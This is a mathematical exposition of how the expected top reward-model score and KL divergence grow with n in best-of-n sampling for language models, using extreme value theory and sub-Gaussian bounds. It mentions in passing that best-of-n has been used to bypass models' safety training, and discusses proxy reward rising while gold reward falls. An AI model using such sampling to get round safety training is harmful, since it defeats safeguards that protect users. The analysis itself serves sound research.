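# How the Maximum Reward Grows with n in Best-of-n Sampling: An Extreme Value Analysis

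## The highest of n scores, and how far selection moves the model

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model answers the same prompt n times, independently, a second model scores each answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number and that developers train on human preferences between answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also calls the method rejection sampling or reranking. It uses extra computation on every question, but it can compete with more complex methods. In WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2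 on best-of-n answers, several groups have distilled the procedure into new models, and others have used it to bypass models' safety training.

The reference policy is the language model that generates the n answers. The score, or proxy reward, is the number that selection maximises. It stands in for the gold reward, which is the quality people care about. Experiments usually use a larger reward model as the gold reward. The expected maximum is the mean of the highest of n scores, and the gain is the expected maximum minus the mean score of a single answer.

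The expected maximum rises with n whenever scores vary. How fast it rises depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, meaning the probability that a score exceeds x when x is large. Most of the tools for working this out come from extreme value theory, the branch of probability that studies the largest of many random quantities.

### The distribution of the top score

For a given prompt, the reference policy samples answers at random, so the score of a single answer is a random number S. F(x) denotes the probability that S is at most x. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the same setup, with a separate F for every prompt. The curve for a benchmark is an average of the curves for its prompts.

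Let M_n be the highest of n scores. It is at most x exactly when all n scores are at most x, and the draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

If a single answer has a 1% chance of exceeding a given score, the best of 100 answers exceeds it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the best of 500 with probability 99%.

The same formula shows where the top score is likely to fall. A single answer exceeds the 1 − 1/n quantile with probability 1/n, so on average one of n answers lies above it. The top score falls below this quantile with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e, about 0.37, as n grows. More generally, the top score falls below the 1 − c/n quantile with probability close to e^(−c), which is 0.95 when c ≈ 0.05 and 0.05 when c ≈ 3. With n = 100, about nine runs in ten therefore produce a top score between the score that 3% of answers exceed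 and the score that 0.05% exceed. A larger n raises both of these scores, but the ratio between the two percentages stays at about 60 to 1.

It often helps to work with ranks instead of scores. If F is continuous, the rank U = F(S) of a single answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is at most u with probability u^n, so it has density n·u^(n−1). Let Q(u) be the score at rank u. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the expected maximum as the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) over u from 0 to 1. The weight n·u^(n−1) is concentrated near u = 1. At n = 100, half of it falls on the top 0.7% of answers, so the bulk of the distribution hardly matters.

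For every score distribution with a finite mean, the (n+1)th answer raises the expected maximum by the integral of F(x)^n·(1 − F(x)) over all x. This gain shrinks as n grows. It shrinks more slowly when the distribution has heavy tails, but it never increases with n.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that selection uses only ranks, so any strictly increasing rescaling of the reward model's scores leaves every choice unchanged. For example, replacing each score by its exponential keeps the same answers but turns Gaussian scores into log-normal ones, so the top score grows much faster with n. A growth law for the score therefore depends on the reward model's scale, and it gives no information about gold reward until someone has measured how the score relates to gold reward.

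### Every score as a function of an exponential variable

A change of variable puts all continuous score distributions on one footing. If U is uniform, then E = −log(1 − U) is a standard exponential variable, one that exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Let h(t) be the score that a single answer exceeds with probability e^(−t); this is the tail quantile function. The score of a random answer then has the same distribution as h(E). Since h never decreases, it preserves order, and the highest score is h applied to the largest of n exponentials:

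M_n = h(max(E_1, …, E_n)) in distribution.

This is the Rényi representation, which Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, write it with a function U(t), the 1 − 1/t quantile, so that h(t) = U(e^t). The representation separates the effect of n from that of the reward model, since n affects only the largest exponential and the reward model affects only h.

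Some examples of h show the range:

- Exponential scores have h(t) = t.
- Scores uniform between 0 and 1 have h(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which flattens against the ceiling.
- Scores with the power-law tail x^(−α) for x ≥ 1 have h(t) = e^(t/α), which curves upward.
- Standard Gaussian scores have no closed form, but h(t) is close to √(2t) for large t.

The largest of n exponentials has an exact mean. Picture n timers that each ring after an independent standard exponential time. The first ring comes after 1/n on average, because n timers are competing to be first. An exponential timer has no memory, so the remaining n − 1 start afresh, and the next ring comes after a further 1/(n − 1). The last timer rings after a mean total of

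H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

the nth harmonic number, which is close to log n + 0.577 (all logarithms here are natural). Johnson (2020), in *Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution*, uses this argument to prove that −log(1 − F(M_n)) has mean H_n for every continuous F. The variance comes from the same timers. It is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which approaches 1.64, so the standard deviation approaches 1.28 and never shrinks.

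The shape of the fluctuations also settles down. The largest exponential is at most log n + z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, and as n grows this tends to exp(−e^(−z)). A variable with that distribution function is a standard Gumbel variable; its mean is 0.577, which accounts for the constant in H_n. For large n, then,

M_n ≈ h(log n + G), with G a standard Gumbel variable.

Doubling n adds log 2, about 0.69, to the argument of h, while chance typically shifts it up or down by 1.28 in a single run. Experimenters therefore learn very little from comparing the best of 100 with the best of 200 once on one prompt, and they have to average over many prompts or repetitions to see the growth.

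### The divergence from the reference policy

Selection changes the distribution of answers that a user receives. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues explain that practitioners want a low divergence because it implies that selection has largely preserved the reference policy's capabilities.

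On ranks the calculation takes three lines. A single answer has a uniform rank, with density 1. The selected answer has a rank V with density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the ratio,

KL = mean of log(n·V^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) × (mean of log V).

Because V is at most u with probability u^n, the variable V^n is itself uniform. The logarithm of a uniform variable has mean −1, so log V has mean −1/n, a step that appears as a corollary in Johnson's paper. Hence

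KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula does not depend on F, so a reward model with extreme outliers and one with a hard upper limit move the model equally far at the same n, provided neither produces ties.

| n | KL in nats | Mean of the largest of n exponentials, H_n | H_n − KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.38 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.19 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 7.49 | 1.58 |

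OpenAI's post compares best-of-n sampling with drawing answers until one lands in a chosen set of probability p, which gives a KL divergence of exactly −log p nats from the original model. If the set is the top 1/n of the distribution, the divergence is log n. Best-of-n sampling is similar but less strict, since the winner sometimes falls below the top 1/n, and its divergence is almost one nat smaller.

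The logarithm also limits how far best-of-n sampling can move the model. In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 answers to each prompt to reach the same distance.

The derivation uses the ranks of the scores, whereas the KL divergence compares distributions over answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is still exact if the score distribution is continuous and strictly increasing and each score belongs to only one answer. Language models choose among finitely many strings, so exactness is an idealisation. Several earlier papers had stated the formula as an equality without these conditions. Beirami and colleagues showed that the equality does not hold in general and that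 log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound, with the true value lower where many draws coincide or tie.

They also showed that if the scores are all distinct and no answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 100 and δ = one in a billion, the overshoot is below 0.00002 nats. Answers several sentences long usually have probabilities far below one in a billion, so the formula is reliable for open-ended text at ordinary n, but not for multiple-choice letters or short numerical answers.

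### Reward as a function of KL

Researchers often plot reward against KL, because KL lets them put best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on the same axis. The curve for best-of-n sampling follows from the two results above. The top score is h of a variable with mean H_n, and the last column of the table shows that H_n exceeds KL by a nearly constant amount, which tends to 1 + 0.577. As a first approximation,

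expected maximum ≈ h(KL + 1.58).

The plot of reward against KL is thus approximately a plot of the tail quantile function, shifted 1.58 nats to the left. Subtracting the mean score from the expected maximum to get the gain lowers the curve by a constant. The curve is a straight line for exponential scores and close to a square root for Gaussian scores. It levels off for uniform scores and bends upward for power-law scores.

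Work on upper bounds supports the same conclusion. Mroueh concludes that only the tail of the reward under the reference policy determines how the achievable gain depends on KL, so a better alignment algorithm cannot improve that dependence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound for scores whose tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. At large n, this bound on the reward is of order (log n)^(1/θ). This is h(log n) for the tail exp(−x^θ) itself, so the bound for the whole class has the same order as the highest score under the heaviest tail in the class.

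The approximation replaces the mean of h with h of the mean, which is accurate only when h is close to a straight line over the range in which the largest exponential fluctuates. The standard deviation of the largest exponential stays at about 1.28 however large n becomes, so more samples alone do not remove the error. The approximation is too high when h is concave and too low when h is convex.

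According to Boucheron and Thomas, h is concave exactly when the distribution's hazard rate never decreases. The hazard rate at x is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. Gaussian, logistic and exponential scores all meet this condition. Exponential scores are the borderline case, where h is a straight line and the approximation is exact.

How much this matters depends heavily on the score distribution. For standard Gaussian scores at n = 100, h(H_n) is 2.54 and the true expected maximum is 2.51, an error of about 1%. For uniform scores, both values approach 1 as n grows, but the true expected maximum is 1/(n + 1) below 1, while the approximation is only about 0.56/n below it, little more than half as far.

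The error can be larger when h is convex. A power-law tail with α = 2 has an expected maximum of about 1.77·√n, while h(H_n) gives 1.33·√n, which grows at the right rate but is a quarter too low. With α = 1 or less, h(H_n) is finite but the expected maximum is infinite for every n, so even the growth rate is meaningless. In such cases the mean depends heavily on rare, enormous scores, which a formula centred on the typical run misses.

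### The three limit laws

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the central result of extreme value theory, describes how M_n fluctuates around its typical value. Fréchet, Fisher, Tippett and von Mises worked it out in stages from 1927, and Gnedenko stated it in general form in 1943. Suppose that for some constants a_n > 0 and b_n, the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n converges as n grows to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Then the limit must be one of three laws, up to a shift and a change of scale.

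| Limit law | Probability of a value up to x | Example of a score distribution | Rescaled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | exponential | M_n − log n |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | power law with tail x^(−α) | M_n / n^(1/α) |
| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−x)^β) for x ≤ 0 | uniform on 0 to 1 (β = 1) | n·(M_n − 1) |

Substituting log n + G into each h in the Rényi representation shows where the three limit laws come from. For exponential scores, this gives log n + G, so the fluctuation is the Gumbel variable itself. For power-law scores, it gives n^(1/α)·e^(G/α), where e^(G/α) has the Fréchet law. For uniform scores, it gives 1 − e^(−G)/n, where −e^(−G) has the reversed Weibull law.

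Kong and Murthy (2026), in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*, write all three as one family,

G_γ(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)), wherever 1 + γx > 0,

with the Gumbel law as the case γ = 0. The number γ is the extreme value index. It is positive for Fréchet limits, where it equals 1/α, and negative for reversed Weibull limits. Their own subject is a gambler who must accept or reject each reward as it arrives, and whose results they compare with those of a prophet who sees all n rewards first. With one reward to keep, the prophet is doing best-of-n sampling.

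The domain of attraction of a limit law is the set of score distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to that law. The condition for membership is that (h(t + g) − h(t))/a approaches (e^(γg) − 1)/γ for every fixed g as t grows, where the scale a may depend on t. Boucheron and Thomas state this condition in terms of U. In the Gumbel domain, where γ = 0, the limit is g, so h is approximately linear on the scale of the fluctuations once t is large enough.

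That straightness is local and doesn't determine how h grows over long ranges. The natural centre b_n is the 1 − 1/n quantile, h(log n), and four distributions in the Gumbel domain show how differently it can grow with n. One of them, an example of Gnedenko's that Johnson also discusses, is a score between 0 and 1 that exceeds x with probability exp(−x/(1 − x)). Its rescaled maxima converge to the Gumbel law even though the score is bounded above by 1.

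| Score distribution (all in the Gumbel domain) | 1 − 1/n quantile at n = 1,000 | at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gnedenko's bounded example | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard Gaussian | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Standard exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Log-normal (exponential of a standard Gaussian) | 22 | 116 |

An engineer who knows only that a reward model's scores belong to the Gumbel domain can predict almost nothing about how much another thousand samples will raise the highest score. The Fréchet domain is more informative because the highest score grows as a power of n set by α, though this power may be multiplied by a factor that varies more slowly than any power of n.

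The theorem also applies only when a limit law exists. Some distributions have no limit law of this kind under any rescaling. One example is the geometric distribution on whole numbers, whose maxima keep jumping between integers. Kong and Murthy observe that the distributions with a limit law are dense among all distributions, meaning that every distribution has one of them arbitrarily close to it. This is limited reassurance for best-of-n sampling, because two distributions can be very close overall and have entirely different far tails.

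Convergence in distribution does not guarantee that means converge, because a mean can depend on outcomes too rare to affect the limiting distribution. *Moments convergence of powered normal extremes* (2016) notes this and credits Pickands with conditions, published in 1968, under which the moments of rescaled maxima do converge. In the right tail, the problem occurs when γ exceeds 1, or in some cases equals it, because the mean score is then infinite. For the left tail, Johnson requires the negative part of the score to have finite moments. If scores fell below −x with probability 1/log x for large x, for instance, the best of n would have mean minus infinity for every n, even if its rescaled distribution converged. Neither problem occurs with a reward model that outputs numbers in a limited range, but both can arise in the idealised distributions that theorists fit to such outputs.

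Where the conditions hold, the expected maximum in the Gumbel domain is h(log n) + 0.577·a_n, with an error small compared with a_n. Boucheron and Thomas note that the variance converges under a stricter condition, that γ is below 1/2, which for a power law means α above 2. Between α = 1 and α = 2, the expected maximum exists and grows as n^(1/α), but the variance of the maximum is infinite, so an experimenter who averages the top scores of repeated runs will see that average jump whenever an exceptional answer appears.

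## Gaussian scores: growth with the square root of log n and of KL

If the scores of a prompt's answers follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from best-of-n sampling grows like σ√(2 log n). KL differs from log n by less than one nat, so the gain also grows like σ√(2KL). This growth is slow, since doubling √(2 log n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 answers to 100 million.

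At large n, the square root comes from the shape of the Gaussian tail. But at small KL, almost any score distribution gives a square root, so a measured square-root curve does not show that the scores are Gaussian.

### An upper bound from the moment generating function

The moment generating function of a random variable X is the mean of e^(tX), regarded as a function of t. For a Gaussian score S with mean μ, the mean of e^(t(S − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Let D_1, …, D_n be the n scores minus μ, and let M be the largest of them, so that the gain is the mean of M. For any t > 0:

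1. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality e^(t × gain) is at most the mean of e^(tM).
2. The number e^(tM) is the largest of the n positive numbers e^(tD_i), so it is at most their sum.
3. The sum has mean n·e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where its two terms are equal. The result is the maximal inequality:

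gain ≤ σ√(2 log n).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to bound the best reward among n candidate answers. The proof does not assume independence, so the bound also holds when the answers are correlated, for instance because they share an opening paragraph.

Only step 3 uses the Gaussian assumption, and it needs only an upper bound on the moment generating function. The same bound therefore holds for any score that is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that the mean of e^(t(S − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. The parameter is at least as large as the standard deviation and can be much larger. Any score confined to an interval of length L is sub-Gaussian with parameter L/2. Mroueh assumes only a sub-Gaussian tail because he considers a hard limit unrealistic for most reward models, which end in a linear layer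 whose output has no built-in maximum.

The bound is somewhat too high at any finite n. Weighting a Gaussian density by e^(tx) moves its centre up by tσ², which is σ√(2 log n) at the chosen t. The mean in step 3 therefore comes mostly from scores near this shifted centre, which few runs contain. With n = 100, about one run in nine produces a score more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean score.

### The matching lower bound

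The upper bound would still hold if the gain stopped growing altogether. To show that it keeps growing, one needs a lower limit on the tail. Take σ = 1 and μ = 0, and let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) be the standard Gaussian density. Differentiation shows that (1/x − 1/x³)·φ(x) equals the integral of (1 − 3/u⁴)·φ(u) from x to infinity. Since 1 − 3/u⁴ is below 1, the integral is smaller than the tail probability, and so

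P(S > x) ≥ (1/x − 1/x³)·φ(x).

Now choose a threshold slightly below the upper bound, x = √(2(1 − ε) log n), for some small positive ε. At this threshold e^(−x²/2) equals n^(−(1−ε)), so the expected number of answers scoring above x is at least

n^ε·(1/x − 1/x³)/√(2π).

The factor n^ε grows faster than x, so this number tends to infinity. If p is the probability that one answer exceeds x, the probability that none of n independent answers does is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np) and tends to zero. The top score therefore exceeds x in almost every run once n is large.

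To turn this into a statement about the mean, one has to check that the remaining runs cannot pull it down. The top score is negative only if all n scores are negative, and such runs lower the mean by at most 0.4/2^(n−1). Hence

expected maximum ≥ x·(1 − e^(−np)) − 0.4/2^(n−1).

The right-hand side divided by √(2 log n) tends to √(1 − ε). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, and the upper bound keeps the ratio of the expected maximum to √(2 log n) at or below 1, that ratio tends to 1. This is the √(2 log n) law. The ratio approaches 1 very slowly.

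The lower bound requires independent answers, which the upper bound does not, and a tail at least as heavy as a Gaussian one. For example, Mroueh states that if the score is positive, and its excess over the mean passes every level t at least as often as the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_ℓ does, then the gain grows at least in proportion to σ_ℓ√(log n). A score with a Gaussian upper tail and an irregular lower half also follows the √(2 log n) law, with σ replaced by the scale of the upper tail, provided its lower tail is not extreme.

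### From log n to KL

For continuous scores log n = KL + 1 − 1/n, and so

σ√(2 log n) = σ√(2KL + 2 − 2/n).

The extra 2 − 2/n matters less as KL grows. At n = 100, √(2KL) is 89% of √(2 log n), and at n = 1,000,000 it is 96%. The gain divided by σ√(2KL) therefore also tends to 1.

The substitution alone does not prove that σ√(2KL) is an upper bound on the gain, since it is smaller than σ√(2 log n), but an information-theoretic argument does. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) considers an analyst who computes m statistics from a dataset and reports the most striking one. If each statistic is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the average error introduced by this choice is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the values of the statistics, a measure in nats of how strongly one depends on the other. When the analyst picks the largest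 of m independent Gaussians, each equally likely to be chosen, I equals log m and the bound is again σ√(2 log m).

In best-of-n sampling, log n measures how strongly the winner's position among the n answers depends on their scores. The KL divergence leaves out the position, which a user never sees, and measures only how the distribution of the winning answer differs from that of a single sampled answer. It is smaller than log n by (n − 1)/n.

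Russo and Zou also bound the mean of the highest k of n scores by σ√(2 log(n/k)). By this measure, a random one of the top 10 answers out of 1,000 is about as good as the best of 100. This is useful to a developer who wants several good answers instead of one.

### A ceiling for every policy

The same optimisation over t gives a limit for any method of changing the model, including reinforcement learning. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let Q be the distribution of answers under the reference policy and P the distribution under some other policy. For any function f of the answer for which the right-hand side is finite,

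mean of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(mean of e^f under Q).

The proof uses a third distribution, R, obtained by multiplying each answer's probability under Q by e^f and dividing by a constant so that the total is 1. The difference KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖R) is the mean under P of the logarithm of R's probability divided by Q's, which equals f minus log(mean of e^f under Q). Since KL(P‖R) is never negative, the inequality follows.

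Now put f = t(S − μ), where S is the score and μ its mean under Q. If scores under Q are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

which is the earlier inequality with KL in place of log n. The best choice is t = √(2KL)/σ, and the ceiling is

gain ≤ σ√(2KL).

No algorithm can exceed it, because the derivation makes no assumption about how P came about.

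The policy that reaches the upper bound multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(tS) and rescales. This makes P = R, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality becomes an equality. Mroueh notes that this exponentially tilted policy is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With Gaussian scores, tilting raises the mean by tσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is t²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2KL) at every KL.

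Aouad and colleagues apply both bounds to the gold reward. In their model, each possible answer has an independent Gaussian gold reward, and a developer learns about these rewards only from M pairwise comparisons. A policy has no information about answers outside the comparisons. Its gain in gold reward is therefore at most σ√(2KL), by the ceiling, and at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), by the maximal inequality. Here p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt, and 2pM is the largest possible expected number of compared answers that suit it. If 2pM is 600, the second bound is 3.6σ, and KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats does not raise the limit on the gain. They also prove that some choice of comparisons and proxy gives a gain of at least σ√(2·min(KL, log(p√(2M)))), up to a factor that tends to 1 as both quantities inside the minimum grow.

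### Best-of-n and the ceiling

For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh combines the ceiling with the upper limit on KL:

0 ≤ gain ≤ σ√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)).

Ties and repeated answers only lower the true KL, so the statement still holds. When σ differs between prompts, applying the bound to each prompt and averaging gives a ceiling for the whole benchmark, equal to the average σ times √(2KL). Prompts whose answers all get the same score contribute nothing.

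Some scores have tails heavier than a Gaussian but still light enough for the moment generating function to exist near zero. Mroueh covers them with the sub-gamma condition, under which the logarithm of the mean of e^(t(S − μ)) is at most t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. The number c is a scale for the heavier part of the tail. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality now gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/(2(1 − ct)).

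The substitution v = t/(1 − ct) makes 1/t equal to 1/v + c, and the right-hand side becomes c·KL + KL/v + vσ²/2. Minimising over v gives

gain ≤ σ√(2KL) + c·KL.

The linear term becomes larger than the square-root term when KL exceeds 2σ²/c². For exponential scores with mean 1, both σ and c equal 1, so the threshold is 2 nats, or about n = 19. With c = 0.1 and σ = 1, the threshold is 200 nats, far more than best-of-n sampling can reach.

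Best-of-n can fall far short of the ceiling σ√(2KL). Scores uniform between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with σ² = 1/12, so their ceiling is √(KL/6). This ceiling rises without limit as n grows, but the gain can never exceed 0.5. At n = 100 the gain is 0.49 and the ceiling is 0.78, and at n = 1,000,000 the ceiling is 1.46. With Gaussian scores, best-of-n comes proportionally close to the ceiling only because the Gaussian tail is heavy enough for the lower bound to apply.

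Mroueh shows that information about the optimised policy can sometimes lower the square-root ceiling. If scores under that policy are also sub-Gaussian, he can replace KL with a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. His introduction concludes that the square-root ceiling "can not be met", which is too strong as a general claim, because the tilted policy meets it when scores are Gaussian. In that case the new bound equals the old one.

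### An example with σ = 1 and n = 100

Suppose a reward model's scores for one prompt are standard Gaussian, and the system returns the best of 100 answers. The mean score is 0, so the gain equals the expected maximum.

The maximal inequality gives an upper bound of √(2 × 4.605) = 3.03. We can get a lower bound from the threshold x = 2. One answer exceeds 2 with probability 0.0228, so at least one of 100 does with probability 1 − 0.9772^100, or 0.90. The expected maximum is therefore at least 2 × 0.90 = 1.80, apart from a negligible correction for runs in which every score is negative.

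At the divergence of 3.62 nats, the ceiling is √(2 × 3.615) = 2.69. The true gain is 2.51, or 93% of the ceiling.

| Quantity (σ = 1, n = 100) | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the threshold x = 2 | 1.80 |
| True gain | 2.51 |
| Ceiling for any policy at the same KL, √(2KL) | 2.69 |
| Maximal inequality, √(2 log n) | 3.03 |

A tilted policy would reach the same gain of 2.51 with a divergence of 2.51²/2, or 3.14 nats, so best-of-100 has about half a nat more divergence than necessary. A tilted policy's scores keep a standard deviation of 1, whereas the spread of the top score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 log n), and this narrowing increases the divergence without raising the mean. The excess is about one nat at n = 1,000,000 and keeps growing, but so slowly that the ratio of the gain to the ceiling still tends to 1.

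Doubling the number of answers to 200 would raise the gain by about 0.24. A reference policy with 10% more spread in its scores would raise it by 0.25 at n = 100.

### Why small shifts give a square root for almost any score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward-model score was approximately linear in √KL during training. They argued, without mentioning tails, that a small change in the policy changes the expected score in proportion to its size and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the change in score is proportional to √KL. The score has a first-order change because the initial policy has not been optimised for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum.

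The calculation needs only a finite variance. Suppose the new policy multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + εg, where g is a fixed, bounded function of the answer with mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, and ε is small. The gain is ε times the covariance between g and the score. The divergence is the mean of (1 + εg)·log(1 + εg), which is ε²s²/2 plus terms of order ε³. Eliminating ε gives

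gain ≈ ρσ√(2KL),

where σ is now the ordinary standard deviation of the score and ρ is its correlation with g. The best possible direction has ρ = 1 and raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how far its score lies above the mean.

In general, the KL divergence caused by a small policy change grows with the square of the change's size. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives this for next-token probabilities, so halving the scale of an update cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter.

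A rigorous version is older than its use with language models. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, asked how far an expected value can move if the true distribution lies within a small divergence of an assumed one. The largest possible increase is

σ√(2KL) + (κ₃/(3σ²))·KL + terms of order KL^(3/2),

where κ₃ is the mean cube of the score's deviation from its mean, a measure of skewness. The leading term depends only on the variance. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the same expansion with the opposite sign, to estimate how much reward an agent could lose if its environment differed slightly from its model.

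For Gaussian scores, κ₃ is zero and Lam's exact solution reduces to σ√(2KL) at every KL. For skewed scores, the square-root formula becomes inaccurate even at small KL. With exponential scores of mean 1, the second term of the expansion reaches 10% of the first at a KL of 0.045.

Lam's theorem assumes that the score's moment generating function is finite near zero, which is false for power-law and log-normal scores. A policy can move a small share δ of its probability onto answers scoring above x, which the reference policy produces with probability q. This adds about δ·log(δ/q) nats of KL and raises the expected score by about δ·x. With a power-law tail, log(1/q) grows only like log x, so taking x larger and δ smaller can keep KL arbitrarily small while the gain grows without limit. The square-root growth holds for any finite-variance score when the direction of change is fixed and the step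 is small, but it does not bound the gain of every policy with small KL.

### What a fitted √KL curve shows

Best-of-n sampling cannot make arbitrarily small shifts, since its smallest step, n = 2, already has a KL of 0.19 nats. For that step there is an exact formula. The density of the winning rank is 2u, so the gain is the covariance between the score and 2U − 1, where U is the rank of a single answer. The standard deviation of 2U − 1 is 1/√3, and so

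gain at n = 2 is ρσ/√3,

with ρ the correlation between an answer's score and its rank. This correlation is 1 for uniform scores, 0.98 for Gaussian scores and 0.87 for exponential scores. The table follows four distributions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, from n = 2 upwards.

| n | KL | √(2KL) | Gain, uniform | Gain, Gaussian | Gain, exponential | Gain, power law with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
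| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |

Up to n = 4, the uniform and Gaussian gains differ by less than 3%, even though the uniform distribution has an upper limit and the Gaussian has none. At n = 100, the Gaussian gain is almost 50% larger than the uniform gain. The power law gives the smallest gain at n = 2 and the largest at n = 100, so an engineer who ranked reward models by their gains at small n could get the reverse of their order at large n.

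Variance alone limits the gain, but this limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as n grows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old probabilities. Mroueh gives an upper bound of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) on this divergence for best-of-n. The resulting bound on the gain is 0.58σ at n = 2, which uniform scores attain. At n = 100 it is 7.0σ, while the sub-Gaussian ceiling is 2.7σ.

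A good fit of reward to √KL at low KL is therefore no evidence about the tail. The slope of the fit, divided by √2, estimates ρσ, where σ is the spread of the scores and ρ measures how well the policy's changes align with them. Bai and colleagues observed that the lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel when all of them were trained and evaluated with the same reward model. Under the small-shift account, ρσ was therefore similar across sizes.

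They inferred from the straight lines that most of their training stayed within the small-shift regime. That is possible, but near-Gaussian scores would give the same straight line at any KL under a tilted policy, so the line alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at a given KL. The Donsker–Varadhan argument proves such a bound for sub-Gaussian scores, with slope σ√2. Exponential scores can exceed it, since the best of 100 gains 4.19 and the bound would be 2.69.

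Only larger divergences can provide evidence about the tail, because that is where the candidate curves separate. Even there, the curves must be fitted to the proxy score that selection maximises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted their curves to gold reward, which can fall while the proxy score is still rising.

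## Gaussian scores at the sample counts people use

For Gaussian scores, √(2 log n) grows at the right rate but is much too high at ordinary sample counts. At n = 100 it exceeds the true gain by 21%, and adding two more terms reduces that error to about 2%. The square root of 2KL stays within 10% of the gain from n = 2 upwards, although the proof that it agrees with the gain holds only for large n.

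The table is for standard Gaussian scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any other Gaussian, multiply the gain by σ.

| n | Exact gain | √(2 log n) | Corrected formula | √(2KL) | Exact gain / √(2KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | 0.748 | 0.622 | 0.908 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.665 | 1.154 | 1.128 | 0.912 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 2.355 | 1.846 | 1.916 | 0.922 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | 2.556 | 2.689 | 0.933 |
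| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | 3.272 | 3.438 | 0.943 |
| 10,000 | 3.852 | 4.292 | 3.873 | 4.052 | 0.950 |

The exact gain has a simple form for very small n, such as 1/√π for n = 2, but not in general. The exact column comes from a numerical integral. The mean of any random variable is the integral over positive x of the probability that it exceeds x minus the probability that it is below −x. For the highest of n standard Gaussians, with Φ the distribution function of a single one, this gives

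expected maximum = integral from 0 to ∞ of [1 − Φ(x)^n − (1 − Φ(x))^n] dx.

The trapezoidal rule with a step of 0.1, from 0 to 10, gives at least six correct decimals for every n in the table.

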